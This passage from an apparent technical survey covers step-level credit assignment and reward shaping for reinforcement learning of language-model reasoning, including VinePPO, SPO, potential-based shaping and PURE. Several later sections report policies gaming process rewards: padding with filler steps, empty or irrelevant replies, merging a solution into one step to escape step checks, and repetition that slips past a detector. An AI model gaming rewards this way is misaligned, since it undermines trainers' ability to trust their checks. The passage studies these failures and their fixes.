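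Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, usually with nine rollouts per step. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. Raising the number of rollouts per step from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy and shortened total training time.

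The researchers then compared the predictions of PPO's value network with averages of 256 rollouts. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though its overall predictions had passed a standard check. Passing that check is therefore not enough to show that a value network can assign credit. The network's errors were also larger later in a solution, possibly because later text was less like anything in its training data.

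VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the average of 256 rollouts 70–90% of the time, compared with at most 65% for the value network. This accuracy depends on the problems as much as on the method. If the true value is 0.5, nine rollouts can't give an estimate that close, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the values must therefore have been near 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are enough.

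### Segment Policy Optimization

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so many rollouts go into measuring differences close to zero. In *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to put segment boundaries where the value is more likely to change. They call a token a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below a threshold, 0.9 in their experiments. SPO divides a response so that every segment has the same number of cutpoints, such as five. A long, predictable calculation can then stay in one segment, while a short passage full of uncertain choices is split into several.

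SPO has two ways of estimating advantages. The chain version works like VinePPO, with nine rollouts at each boundary that the trainer discards after measuring the value. The tree version also trains on the rollouts:

1. The policy writes six different openings of a fixed length.
2. It continues each opening in six ways, again for a fixed length.
3. It completes each of the resulting 36 texts in six ways, giving 216 responses.
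4. Each complete response gets a value of 1 or 0, and every earlier segment gets the average value of the segments that branch from it.
5. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average for all segments with the same parent.

The average in the last line is also the parent's estimated value, so the tree measures the same before-and-after difference as the chain. Sharing text also reduces the number of tokens sampled. If responses are 2,000 tokens long and each of the first two segments has 600 tokens, the tree takes about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses.

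The estimates get noisier further down the tree. A first segment has 36 completions below it, a second segment has six, and a final segment has only its own outcome. Training on 216 responses to one question could make the policy overfit to that question, so Guo and colleagues spread the responses over eight rounds of training. As a result, some responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being trained.

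SPO applies a segment's advantage only to its cutpoint tokens. This probability mask is a form of selective weighting, and it had a large effect on the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Without mask (%) | With mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO, chain version | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 11 points, but adding only the mask to GRPO produced nearly eight of those points. When both methods used the mask, measuring segments separately added 3.1 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask may reduce overfitting by ignoring tokens the policy already generates with near certainty.

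Segments with two cutpoints worked slightly better than those with five, and those with 100 did much worse. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model trained using SPO, with far fewer segments, did about as well as one trained using VinePPO.

For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the tree version, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. They tested it with three limits on response length.

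| Test and token limit | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO, tree version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| MATH500, 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| MATH500, 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024, 2K | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, 4K | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2024, 32K | 26.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

SPO's lead on MATH500 almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish, and the two methods tie on AIME at both longer token limits. SPO mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. The segments were also coarse, because the tree had only three levels and everything after the first 1,200 tokens counted as one segment.

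### How GRPO already estimates step values

Some of the responses in a GRPO group may begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that ordinary GRPO then makes the same update as a method with step-level rewards. The proof compares the total update for each shared token:

1. Let λ be the set of responses that share some opening text. GRPO gives each response i the advantage a_i = (r_i − r̄_G)/σ_G, where r̄_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards.
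2. A token in the shared text has the same context in every response in λ, so its gradient g is the same each time.
3. The token's total contribution to the update is therefore g × Σ a_i.
4. The sum Σ a_i equals the number of responses in λ times (r̄_λ − r̄_G)/σ_G, where r̄_λ is their average reward.
5. Giving every response in λ the advantage (r̄_λ − r̄_G)/σ_G at that token would produce exactly the same total.

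Repeating this for every token covers the whole update. Each response in λ is one continuation of the shared text, so the average r̄_λ is a rollout estimate of that text's value. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the trainer makes one update per batch.

The averaging that makes flat credit work can therefore begin within a single group. Suppose half of a group's responses are correct, and four responses share the same first two steps. If three of those four are correct, the tokens in the shared steps get an average advantage of +0.5, so GRPO rewards those steps despite the one failure.

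However, this hidden reward compares the text so far with the start of the problem, not with the text just before the step. With the usual values, the steps in the pens problem would get averages of +0.2, +0.4, −0.8 and −1.0, so step 4 would get the largest penalty even though the mistake is in step 3.

The responses must also match token for token. "12 pens make 4 packs" and "Twelve pens make four packs" have no shared opening, so GRPO can't combine their results this way. Sullivan and Koller measured overlap in groups of 6 and 36 responses and report that substantial overlap is common in real training. But two responses can't share text again after they diverge, so the estimates cover only the beginnings, and the rest of each response keeps its plain outcome reward.

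Sullivan and Koller also argue that GRPO gives too much weight to openings that many responses share. If most of those responses fail, the update can lower the probability of the shared opening, which makes any successful response that begins with it less likely too. They add a factor that corrects for the number of responses sharing each step, and report better accuracy on reasoning tests and about twice the training speed.

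### Restarting from a faulty thought

VinePPO and SPO spread their rollouts over the whole response. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which concentrates them at one suspected mistake. SRPO starts with a failed response and asks the policy to identify the first incorrect thought. It keeps the text before that thought and samples four new continuations. GRPO then compares the four with each other and trains the policy only on the new tokens. The policy also trains on four ordinary responses generated from the prompt.

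In the pens example, if the policy correctly identifies step 3 as the error, it restarts after step 2, where it succeeds 70% of the time. If three of the four continuations succeed, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, while steps 1 and 2 are left unchanged. If the policy wrongly identifies step 4 as the error, it restarts after "8 + 5 = 12", where it succeeds only 10% of the time. There is then about a 66% chance that all four continuations fail, in which case the policy learns nothing from them.

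The paper includes a theorem about the benefit of choosing good restart points. Let p be the share of visited states from which some other action would improve the expected reward by at least a fixed amount. Compared with random restarts, a perfect guide to these states multiplies the required number of samples by p², and the guaranteed improvement per update grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. If one state in ten qualifies, training with the guide needs a hundredth as many samples. The theorem covers a single update and counts only the compute-intensive rollouts, not the checks needed to find good states.

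A real policy is much less reliable at choosing where to restart. In a test on coding problems, about half of the policy's restarts were at or before the first error identified by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the policy restarted after the error and so kept it.

The coding experiment also compared SRPO with restarts from a random thought. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO, while random restarts did no better than GRPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on where the policy restarts. The test used held-out checks on the training problems, so it doesn't show how well the models handle new problems.

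Results on other tasks are harder to interpret. The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, with eight rollouts per prompt for each method. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. But on new olympiad problems from the same source as the training set, Qwen scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO.

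Qwen's largest gain was in physics, where it scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, although the SRPO result had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. Training on 400 mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model much physics, so the gain more likely came from a change in how it approached questions or formatted answers.

### Replacing rollouts with a reference solution

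Sampling is expensive for long responses. *RREDCoT* reports that measuring values for 30 AIME problems, with up to 40 segments each, took 100 GPU-hours. Its own method avoids new rollouts by using a known answer y* and a written solution u*. After each segment, the policy's probabilities provide two numbers:

- R̂_t is the probability of y* if the policy stops reasoning and answers now.
- v̂_t is the probability of u* as the next text, which stands in for the chance of succeeding by continuing to reason.

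A segment's credit is the change in R̂ plus the change in v̂. The trainer normalizes these credits and uses them to divide the response's advantage among its segments. Computing the probabilities requires extra passes through the model but doesn't require generating new text. The training runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO.

The drawback is that a problem can have many good solutions. With one reference, v̂ is too low by the total probability of all other solutions that reach a right answer. Suppose the reference solution for the pens works out the price of one pen and multiplies by 12. Grouping the pens into packs is just as good, but it may make the reference text less likely and so get little credit. The researchers expect the probabilities of similar solutions to rise and fall together, in which case changes in v̂ would still be informative. They acknowledge that the estimates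 could be meaningless when good solutions are very different.

The credits had a relatively high correlation with values from rollouts, especially later in the response. Attribution scores based on gradients or on removing segments instead correlated strongly with each other. This supports the earlier concern that attribution alone doesn't measure what leads to a right answer.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with responses of up to 25,000 tokens gave these results:

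| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 |

RREDCoT also led by about two points on two other mathematics tests. Its training responses could be much longer than those in the VinePPO and SPO experiments, which makes the result more relevant to current reasoning models. But RREDCoT used more compute and had reference solutions to guide its credits, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain. A smaller experiment that replaced the reference solutions with the model's own answers gave mixed results.

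### Long responses, hard problems and changing policies

Sampling eight rollouts at each segment boundary of a 20,000-token response with 40 equal segments would take about 3.2 million tokens, or 160 times the length of the response, if each rollout were as long as the text it replaces. If the number of segments is fixed, the number of sampled tokens grows in proportion to the response's length rather than to the square of its length, but each segment covers more text as responses get longer.

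Cutting rollouts short saves compute but biases the estimated value downward when unfinished rollouts count as failures. In *RREDCoT*'s tests, a length limit cut off many continuations, including some that would have reached the right answer. The bias may be worst early in a response, when the policy has the most left to generate.

Rollouts also provide little information when success is rare. Suppose a good step on a hard problem doubles the policy's chance of success, from 2% to 4%. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, there is about a 61% chance that all 16 fail, which would give the step an estimated advantage of zero. Measuring the improvement reliably would take hundreds of rollouts, and these are the problems where a policy most needs to improve. Rollouts are similarly uninformative on very easy problems because nearly all of them succeed.

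Because values depend on the policy, the measured advantages change during training. If the policy learns to check its addition, step 3 will lower the value by less than 0.6. The trainer has to keep sampling as the policy changes or accept estimates that are partly out of date.

### When does a restart measure cause and effect?

Restarting from the same text looks like a controlled experiment, since the segment is the only thing that changes. Zhang sets out the conditions under which the result can be read as a causal effect:

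effect = E[reward with the actual segment − reward with an alternative segment]

Both branches must start from the same state and use the same policy, length limit, answer checker and source of randomness. The experimenter must also specify where the alternative comes from. Then the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

A segment's effect can validly be measured against different alternatives, and the result depends on which one is used. VinePPO compares a segment with whatever the policy would usually write, which gives "8 + 5 = 12" an effect of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If the value after "8 + 5 = 13" is 0.85, comparing the mistake with the correct addition gives 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75.

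For a written solution, the text contains nearly everything that affects what the policy writes next. Zhang notes that feeding the text back into a model can still differ slightly from resuming the original computation, because the stored internal results and random-number state may not match. Running several supposedly identical branches shows how much variation this causes, and effects smaller than that aren't reliable.

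Sampling new continuations is harder for agents because their actions can change files, web pages and other things that the text doesn't fully record. Restoring only the conversation gives the two branches different starting points.

Zhang proves that past records may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden setting is on half the time, and an agent that chooses tool A when it is on and tool B when it is off always succeeds. The records would be identical whether A works with either setting and B works only when it is off, or B works with either setting and A works only when it is on. Always using A would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points over always using B in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second. Finding out which case is true requires trying the other tool with the hidden setting restored.

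## How do segment rewards enter training without distorting its goal?

Once rollouts, a judge or a value network has scored every step, the trainer has to decide how to combine the scores. Even accurate scores can reinforce the wrong behavior if they are combined badly. The pens response has values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 after its four steps. Suppose the policy adds a filler line after step 2, such as "Let us continue carefully", which leaves the value at 0.7.

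| Way of combining the scores | Four steps | One filler line | Ten filler lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 1.4 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Sum of changes in value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing the segment values rewards the policy for padding. A correct four-step solution with values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.85 and 1 has a sum of 3.15, and a wrong response can exceed that by adding three filler lines. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer only raises the number of filler lines needed to four.

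The trainer also chooses whether to credit each step with only its own reward or with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. With the sum, penalties for later mistakes lower the step's credit.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner whose main reward is rare. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

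F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem says that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse. If an extra reward for transitions has to be safe in every possible problem, it must have this form, apart from a positive rescaling of the reward or an added constant. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked it.

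The proof adds up the extra rewards over a response of T steps:

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), for t from 0 to T − 1

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the finished response has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0). Since s_0 is the prompt, the same amount is subtracted from the reward of every response to it, and their ranking stays the same.

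For the pens, let Φ be the value and γ be 1, and set the potential of a finished response to zero. The wrong response gets extra rewards of +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. The correct one gets +0.1, +0.1, +0.15 and −0.85. Both sets add up to −0.5, so with outcome rewards of 0 and 1 the totals are −0.5 and +0.5, and the correct response still leads by exactly 1. (The −0.85 arrives together with the outcome reward, so the last step earns +0.15 overall.)

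The final potential must be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 result by Grześ for tasks of finite length. If the trainer instead keeps a PRM's score as the final potential, and the PRM gives 0.9 to a polished wrong solution and 0.4 to a clumsy correct one, the correct solution's reward lead over the wrong one shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

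*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses only the total in GRPO. Its potential is a learned score for the quality of the reasoning, with the prompt's score set to zero. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the score of the complete response, so the method never needs to compute the others. This saves computation, but the bonus applies to the whole response and gives no credit to particular steps. The bonus also differs between responses, so the standard proof does not cover it without some further condition.

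The guarantee has a cost that is easy to miss. With γ = 1 and credit that reaches to the end, the credit for a step is

outcome − Φ(text before the step)

The second term doesn't depend on the step the policy chose, so it is a baseline that doesn't change the expected update. For the step scores to change what the policy learns, the trainer has to limit how many later changes in potential count toward each step, and errors in the scores then matter. Suppose the potential is 0.7 before step 3, and a scorer overlooks the mistake in that step and reports 0.8 after it. The step gets +0.1 if it is credited only with its own change, but −0.7 if all later changes count too, because the final answer is wrong and scores 0.

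### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem holds for a learned scorer, since Φ can be any function, though it may not hold if the scorer changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. But *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a model of response length as a potential, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the scorer and the policy update together.

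The potentials cancel only if the number added on reaching a state is also the number subtracted on leaving it. This holds when one version of the scorer marks the whole response. If the old version adds 0.7 on reaching the state after step 2 and a new version subtracts 0.5 on leaving it, 0.2 of reward is left over, and this amount can differ between responses. It is therefore safer to update the scorer only between batches, so that a single version scores each batch.

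Discounting can distort the training goal when the shaping formula and the return use different factors. If F uses γ = 0.99 but the trainer adds up rewards without a discount, each intermediate state subtracts 1% of its potential from the total. Over 150 steps at a potential of 0.7, this adds up to about −1, enough to cancel the reward for a correct answer. If F omits γ but the return is discounted, the same 150 steps add about 0.5, so the policy is rewarded for staying in high-potential states. Even when the factors match, the theorem applies only to the discounted goal, in which a correct answer after 150 steps contributes 0.22 to the return.

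Some methods use a discount to discourage long reasoning. *SHAPE* (2026) makes its discount depend on length, so a segment reduces the reward unless it raises the potential enough. This deliberately changes the goal from correct answers to correct answers in few tokens.

Group normalization can also restore the incentive to pad responses. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes individual step scores across the group. Suppose all the responses in a group fail in the same way as the pens response. The average change in value per step is −0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A filler line's change of 0 is above that average, so it receives a normalized reward of about +0.44. Normalizing only the response totals avoids this, because every total contains the same constant.

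*TACO* (2026) is a method for training models that use tools. It compares the correctness of a trial answer before and after a tool call, and rewards the difference. The paper proves invariance for the shaping formula but, unusually, also states that the proof doesn't guarantee invariance for the complete training method, because that method uses GRPO normalization and an approximate measure of value.

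### Progress measured by another policy

Crediting each step with its own change in the policy's value adds little when the outcome reward is already there. The policy's advantage is its outcome-based credit minus a baseline, so adding a multiple α of it scales the expected update by 1 + α and leaves the direction alone. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measured progress with a different policy, the prover. Their credit for a step is

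Q^π + αA^μ

Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, and A^μ is the change in the prover's chance of success. Each step gets only its own A^μ, because adding the values from later steps would make the terms cancel and leave another baseline.

A good prover must distinguish the policy's better steps from its worse ones. Setlur and colleagues suggest starting with a prover that samples K attempts from the policy and succeeds if any is correct. The table shows this prover applied to the pens mistake and to a good step on a hard problem.

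| Prover | Pens mistake: chance before and after | Reward | Hard problem: chance before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.70, 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.02, 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.99, 0.34 | −0.65 | 0.08, 0.15 | +0.07 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00, 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.48, 0.73 | +0.25 |

A prover with 32 attempts almost always recovers from the addition error, so the mistake barely changes its success rate, but on the hard problem it gives the clearest signal of the three. The right prover strength therefore depends on the problem. In tests where the score guided a search over possible steps, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did better with best of 4 than with best of 2 or best of 32.

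Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement from one small update, assuming exact advantages for every possible step. Up to constants, the bound is

learning rate × (variance of A^μ + average of A^μ × A^π)

Both terms are computed over the steps the policy might write next. The first is large when those steps differ sharply in how much they help the prover, and the second is negative when the steps that help the prover tend to hurt the policy. The formula does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. In the training experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover gave the best results even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

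For those experiments, the researchers trained a verifier to predict A^μ, so the prover did not have to generate rollouts during reinforcement learning. On MATH, the resulting policies scored more than 7 points above policies trained on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The policies also found correct solutions more often when allowed many attempts, probably because a failed response can still earn credit for the steps that made progress, so the policy keeps trying promising openings.

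The sixfold saving excludes the compute needed for the verifier. For each base policy, the verifier's training set had over 300,000 partial solutions with 20 rollouts per solution, or about 6 million rollouts. Responses were also limited to 512 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning traces.

Using the prover's value in the reward, instead of the change in that value, ruined training. The policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", whatever the question. That line makes no progress, but it has a high value under a capable prover because the prover can still solve the problem after it. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several training runs.

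### What happened when trainers summed PRM scores

Policies also exploit summed scores from an ordinary PRM. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on mathematics problems. The reward was 5 for a correct answer, plus a PRM score of at most 1 for each step.

The policy soon wrote long lists of tiny steps. One response to a question about a number sequence opened with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), ended with single words and an emoji, and earned a total return of 146. The PRM scored the final steps low, at 0.12 to 0.20 each. But any positive score adds to the sum, and about 40 steps at 0.13 are worth more than a correct answer.

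Common remedies for long responses did not solve the problem. Averaging the scores over the steps still rewards repeating a high-scoring line. For example, one filler line raises the average for the pens response from 0.35 to 0.42. A fixed penalty per step fails when the repeated line scores more than the penalty. In tests on artificially padded solutions, a solution that repeated its last sentence many times could score higher than the original under either remedy.

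Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, Clip, sets a threshold η and removes all positive rewards:

r_k = min(score_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.5, the values in the pens response become 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.5. A filler line gets no reward at 0.7 but a negative reward after the mistake.

The second correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

r_k = score_k − score_{k+1}

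The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the outcome reward covers it. Subtracting the next step's score from the current one is the reverse of measuring progress. In the pens example, the rewards are −0.1, +0.6, +0.1 and 0, which appears to reward step 2 for the mistake that follows it. But adding up the rewards from each step onwards gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Each step is therefore credited with its own score, whatever comes later, and the total for the response is the first step's score.

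Delta therefore stops padding from raising the total reward, but it doesn't remove every reason to write filler. If the PRM scores correctness, a safe line that adds nothing might get 0.97 while a risky calculation averages 0.8. The outcome reward has to offset that difference.

The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, using either its most likely answer or a randomly sampled one. All the trained versions include the outcome reward.

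| Training reward | Most likely answer (%) | Sampled answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Outcome only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Summed PRM scores, after epoch 1 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Normalized PRM scores, after epoch 2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Normalized PRM scores, after epoch 5 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The corrections clearly prevented the collapse, but they improved only slightly on outcome rewards alone. Across the six models in the study, Clip and Delta together raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points for the most likely answer and 1.2 points for sampled answers. The largest reported gain was 28.5 points, for sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, but the outcome reward alone produced 27.2 of those points.

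### Judging a solution by its worst step

Best-of-n tests often score a solution by its weakest step, while reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch is the main reason policies end up gaming the reward. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximize the lowest step score. Steps up to and including the worst one receive that lowest score as credit, and later steps receive zero.

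PURE gets this result by changing the rewards before the usual summation:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The exponential gives low scores more weight, and a small T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest. Suppose a PRM that judges correctness scores the four steps in the pens example +0.8, +0.8, −0.9 and −0.4. With T = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the new rewards are about 0, 0, −0.89 and 0. The sum of the new rewards from each step onwards is roughly −0.9 for steps 1 to 3 and roughly zero for step 4.

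Ordinary summation gives the four steps credits of +0.3, −0.5, −1.3 and −0.4. If the policy opens with two extra planning steps that score +0.8 each, the first step's credit rises to +1.9, while the lowest score stays at −0.9. However, using the minimum gives the two correct steps the same penalty as the mistake, much as an outcome reward would.

The minimum also suits correctness scores better than values. Correctness scores can be lowest at the mistake itself, whereas values are usually lowest at the end of a failed response, so their minimum repeats the outcome.

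Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed its scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% that the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored before this training. The policy had learned to write planning steps and skip the solution, because planning scored well and attempts to solve the problem sometimes contained errors.

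| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum of PRM scores | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum, plus outcomes on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The versions with a PRM took about 30% as many training steps as outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on one MATH test. The combined version used only 800 answer keys, although its PRM depended on a large set of human step labels.

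Nearly all of the 5-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, where the combined version solved 33 of 40 problems and the outcome version solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference is 0.6 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved in each run, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly, which is some evidence of a benefit, though probably one smaller than 5 points.

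### Rewarding only new progress

A step reward can also be given only once for each level of progress. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. One-time bonuses for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, though they can still change which attempt scores higher.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a reward of the second kind into a method called SWAP. They divide the reasoning into segments of about 350 tokens and measure ℓ_k, the average log probability per token of the correct answer after segment k. The reward is

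Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − highest earlier ℓ)

A segment is rewarded only if it raises the answer's probability above every earlier level, including the one before any reasoning. Suppose the answer is a single token and its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, then to 0.85 after the model corrects its addition. The rewards, measured as gains in natural log probability, are 0.18, 0.15, 0 and 0.19. If the method rewarded every rise, the correction would earn 2.14, and the policy could increase its reward by making mistakes and then fixing them.

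The rewards add up to the highest ℓ minus the starting ℓ, so repetition can't increase the total. But a response loses no reward when the probability falls. The original pens response, for example, would keep its 0.33 for the first two steps despite the wrong answer. SWAP therefore applies step rewards only to responses that end with the correct answer, which means good steps in failed responses get no extra reward.

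The method then adds a penalty for length. Its target, L*, is the median length of the correct responses in the group. For a response of length L above the target, the total penalty is

P = λ(L − L*)/L*

SWAP divides the total penalty P among the segments in proportion to exp(−g_k/τ), where g_k is the change in ℓ over the segment and τ controls how uneven the shares are. With λ = 1, a 6,000-token response and a 4,000-token target give P = 0.5. If τ = 0.5, two segments with gains of 0.5 and 0 would receive penalties of 0.13 and 0.37. The median rises with difficulty, so harder problems allow longer reasoning.

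The researchers compared several versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Outcome with a penalty on total length | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Same, with an equal penalty per segment | 53.4 | 4,676 |
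| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Dividing the length penalty according to progress used a quarter fewer tokens than dividing it equally, with the same average accuracy, though the equal version scored two points higher on AIME 2025. The step rewards seem to account for most of the accuracy gain over the version with only an outcome reward and a length penalty. But when step rewards were the only reward, the model did worse than before training.

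For a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP cut trace length from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%. The results are relevant to current reasoning models because the traces are long. However, the segments are also long, and the reward still depends on answer probabilities, which can rise because the text hints at the answer.

### How policies game step rewards

Bounding the reward stops the policy from earning more by padding its solutions, but it creates other ways to cheat. In an early version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average step reward from every step. Suppose two sound solutions each have a total reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.1. After the subtraction, a four-step solution has a reward of 0.4, while a one-step solution has 0.7. The policy therefore learned to put its entire solution into one very long step, so the PRM could no longer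 check the reasoning step by step. They fixed this by using a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

The policy could also stop solving problems altogether. When PURE trained it with PRM scores alone, it eventually produced empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." These contain no false step, and a PRM that reads from left to right has no information about whether more steps will follow. The failure appeared at step 270 in the main run and occurred in every experiment without outcome rewards. The PRM was good at finding errors, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier PRM listed there, but this did not prevent the failure.

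Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, since an empty response never earns an outcome reward. But adding outcome rewards is not enough by itself. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave every correct answer five times the maximum reward for a step, and the policy still abandoned correct answers because the sum of step scores had no limit. In PURE's experiments, training with summed step scores collapsed even when final answers were checked on the same share of problems.

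The second defence, which PRIME relies on, is to keep updating the scorer. Cheng and colleagues call for repeatedly training the PRM on the policy's new responses but did not test this. Setlur and colleagues kept their verifier fixed, and the gains lasted even after the policy had become much stronger than the prover. A reward for progress may need fewer updates because it gives filler close to zero from the start. A scorer can learn to recognize a trick from new labels only after the policy has begun to use it.

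The third way is to limit the scorer's weight. SWAP multiplies its step credit by 0.3, and accuracy on the hardest problems fell sharply when this weight went above about 0.4. Piao and Park similarly cap token adjustments at 10%. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of PURE's step rewards, training ran normally for 360 steps and then collapsed within five more.

The collapse began with long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct. Each one earned an outcome reward, so the mixed reward that had prevented empty responses now reinforced repetition. The PRM didn't give them low scores either, because its training data contained nothing similar. The researchers tried withholding the outcome reward from these responses, using a program that measured repeated text, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program could not detect.

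## Can a reward model learn to rank steps instead of scoring each one?

Most PRMs learn to predict a separate label for each step. Steps 1 and 2 of the pens response would both get the label "correct", although step 2 leaves the policy closer to the answer. A ranking loss trains a reward model on comparisons between steps, such as step 2 over step 1, so that better steps get higher scores.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

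A pointwise loss compares each score with its own target. The usual choice for PRMs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is cross-entropy:

loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

Here c is the label, 1 or 0, and p is the predicted probability that the step is correct. Each step adds its own term, and no term relates one step's score to another's.

A pairwise loss uses two scores at a time. If item i should rank above item j, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Q_i − Q_j), where Q is an item's score. Yin and colleagues used this loss to compare whole responses.

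A listwise loss covers a complete ranking. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of the order 1, 2, …, n, from best to worst:

P(order) = Π_k [exp(Q_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(Q_j)]

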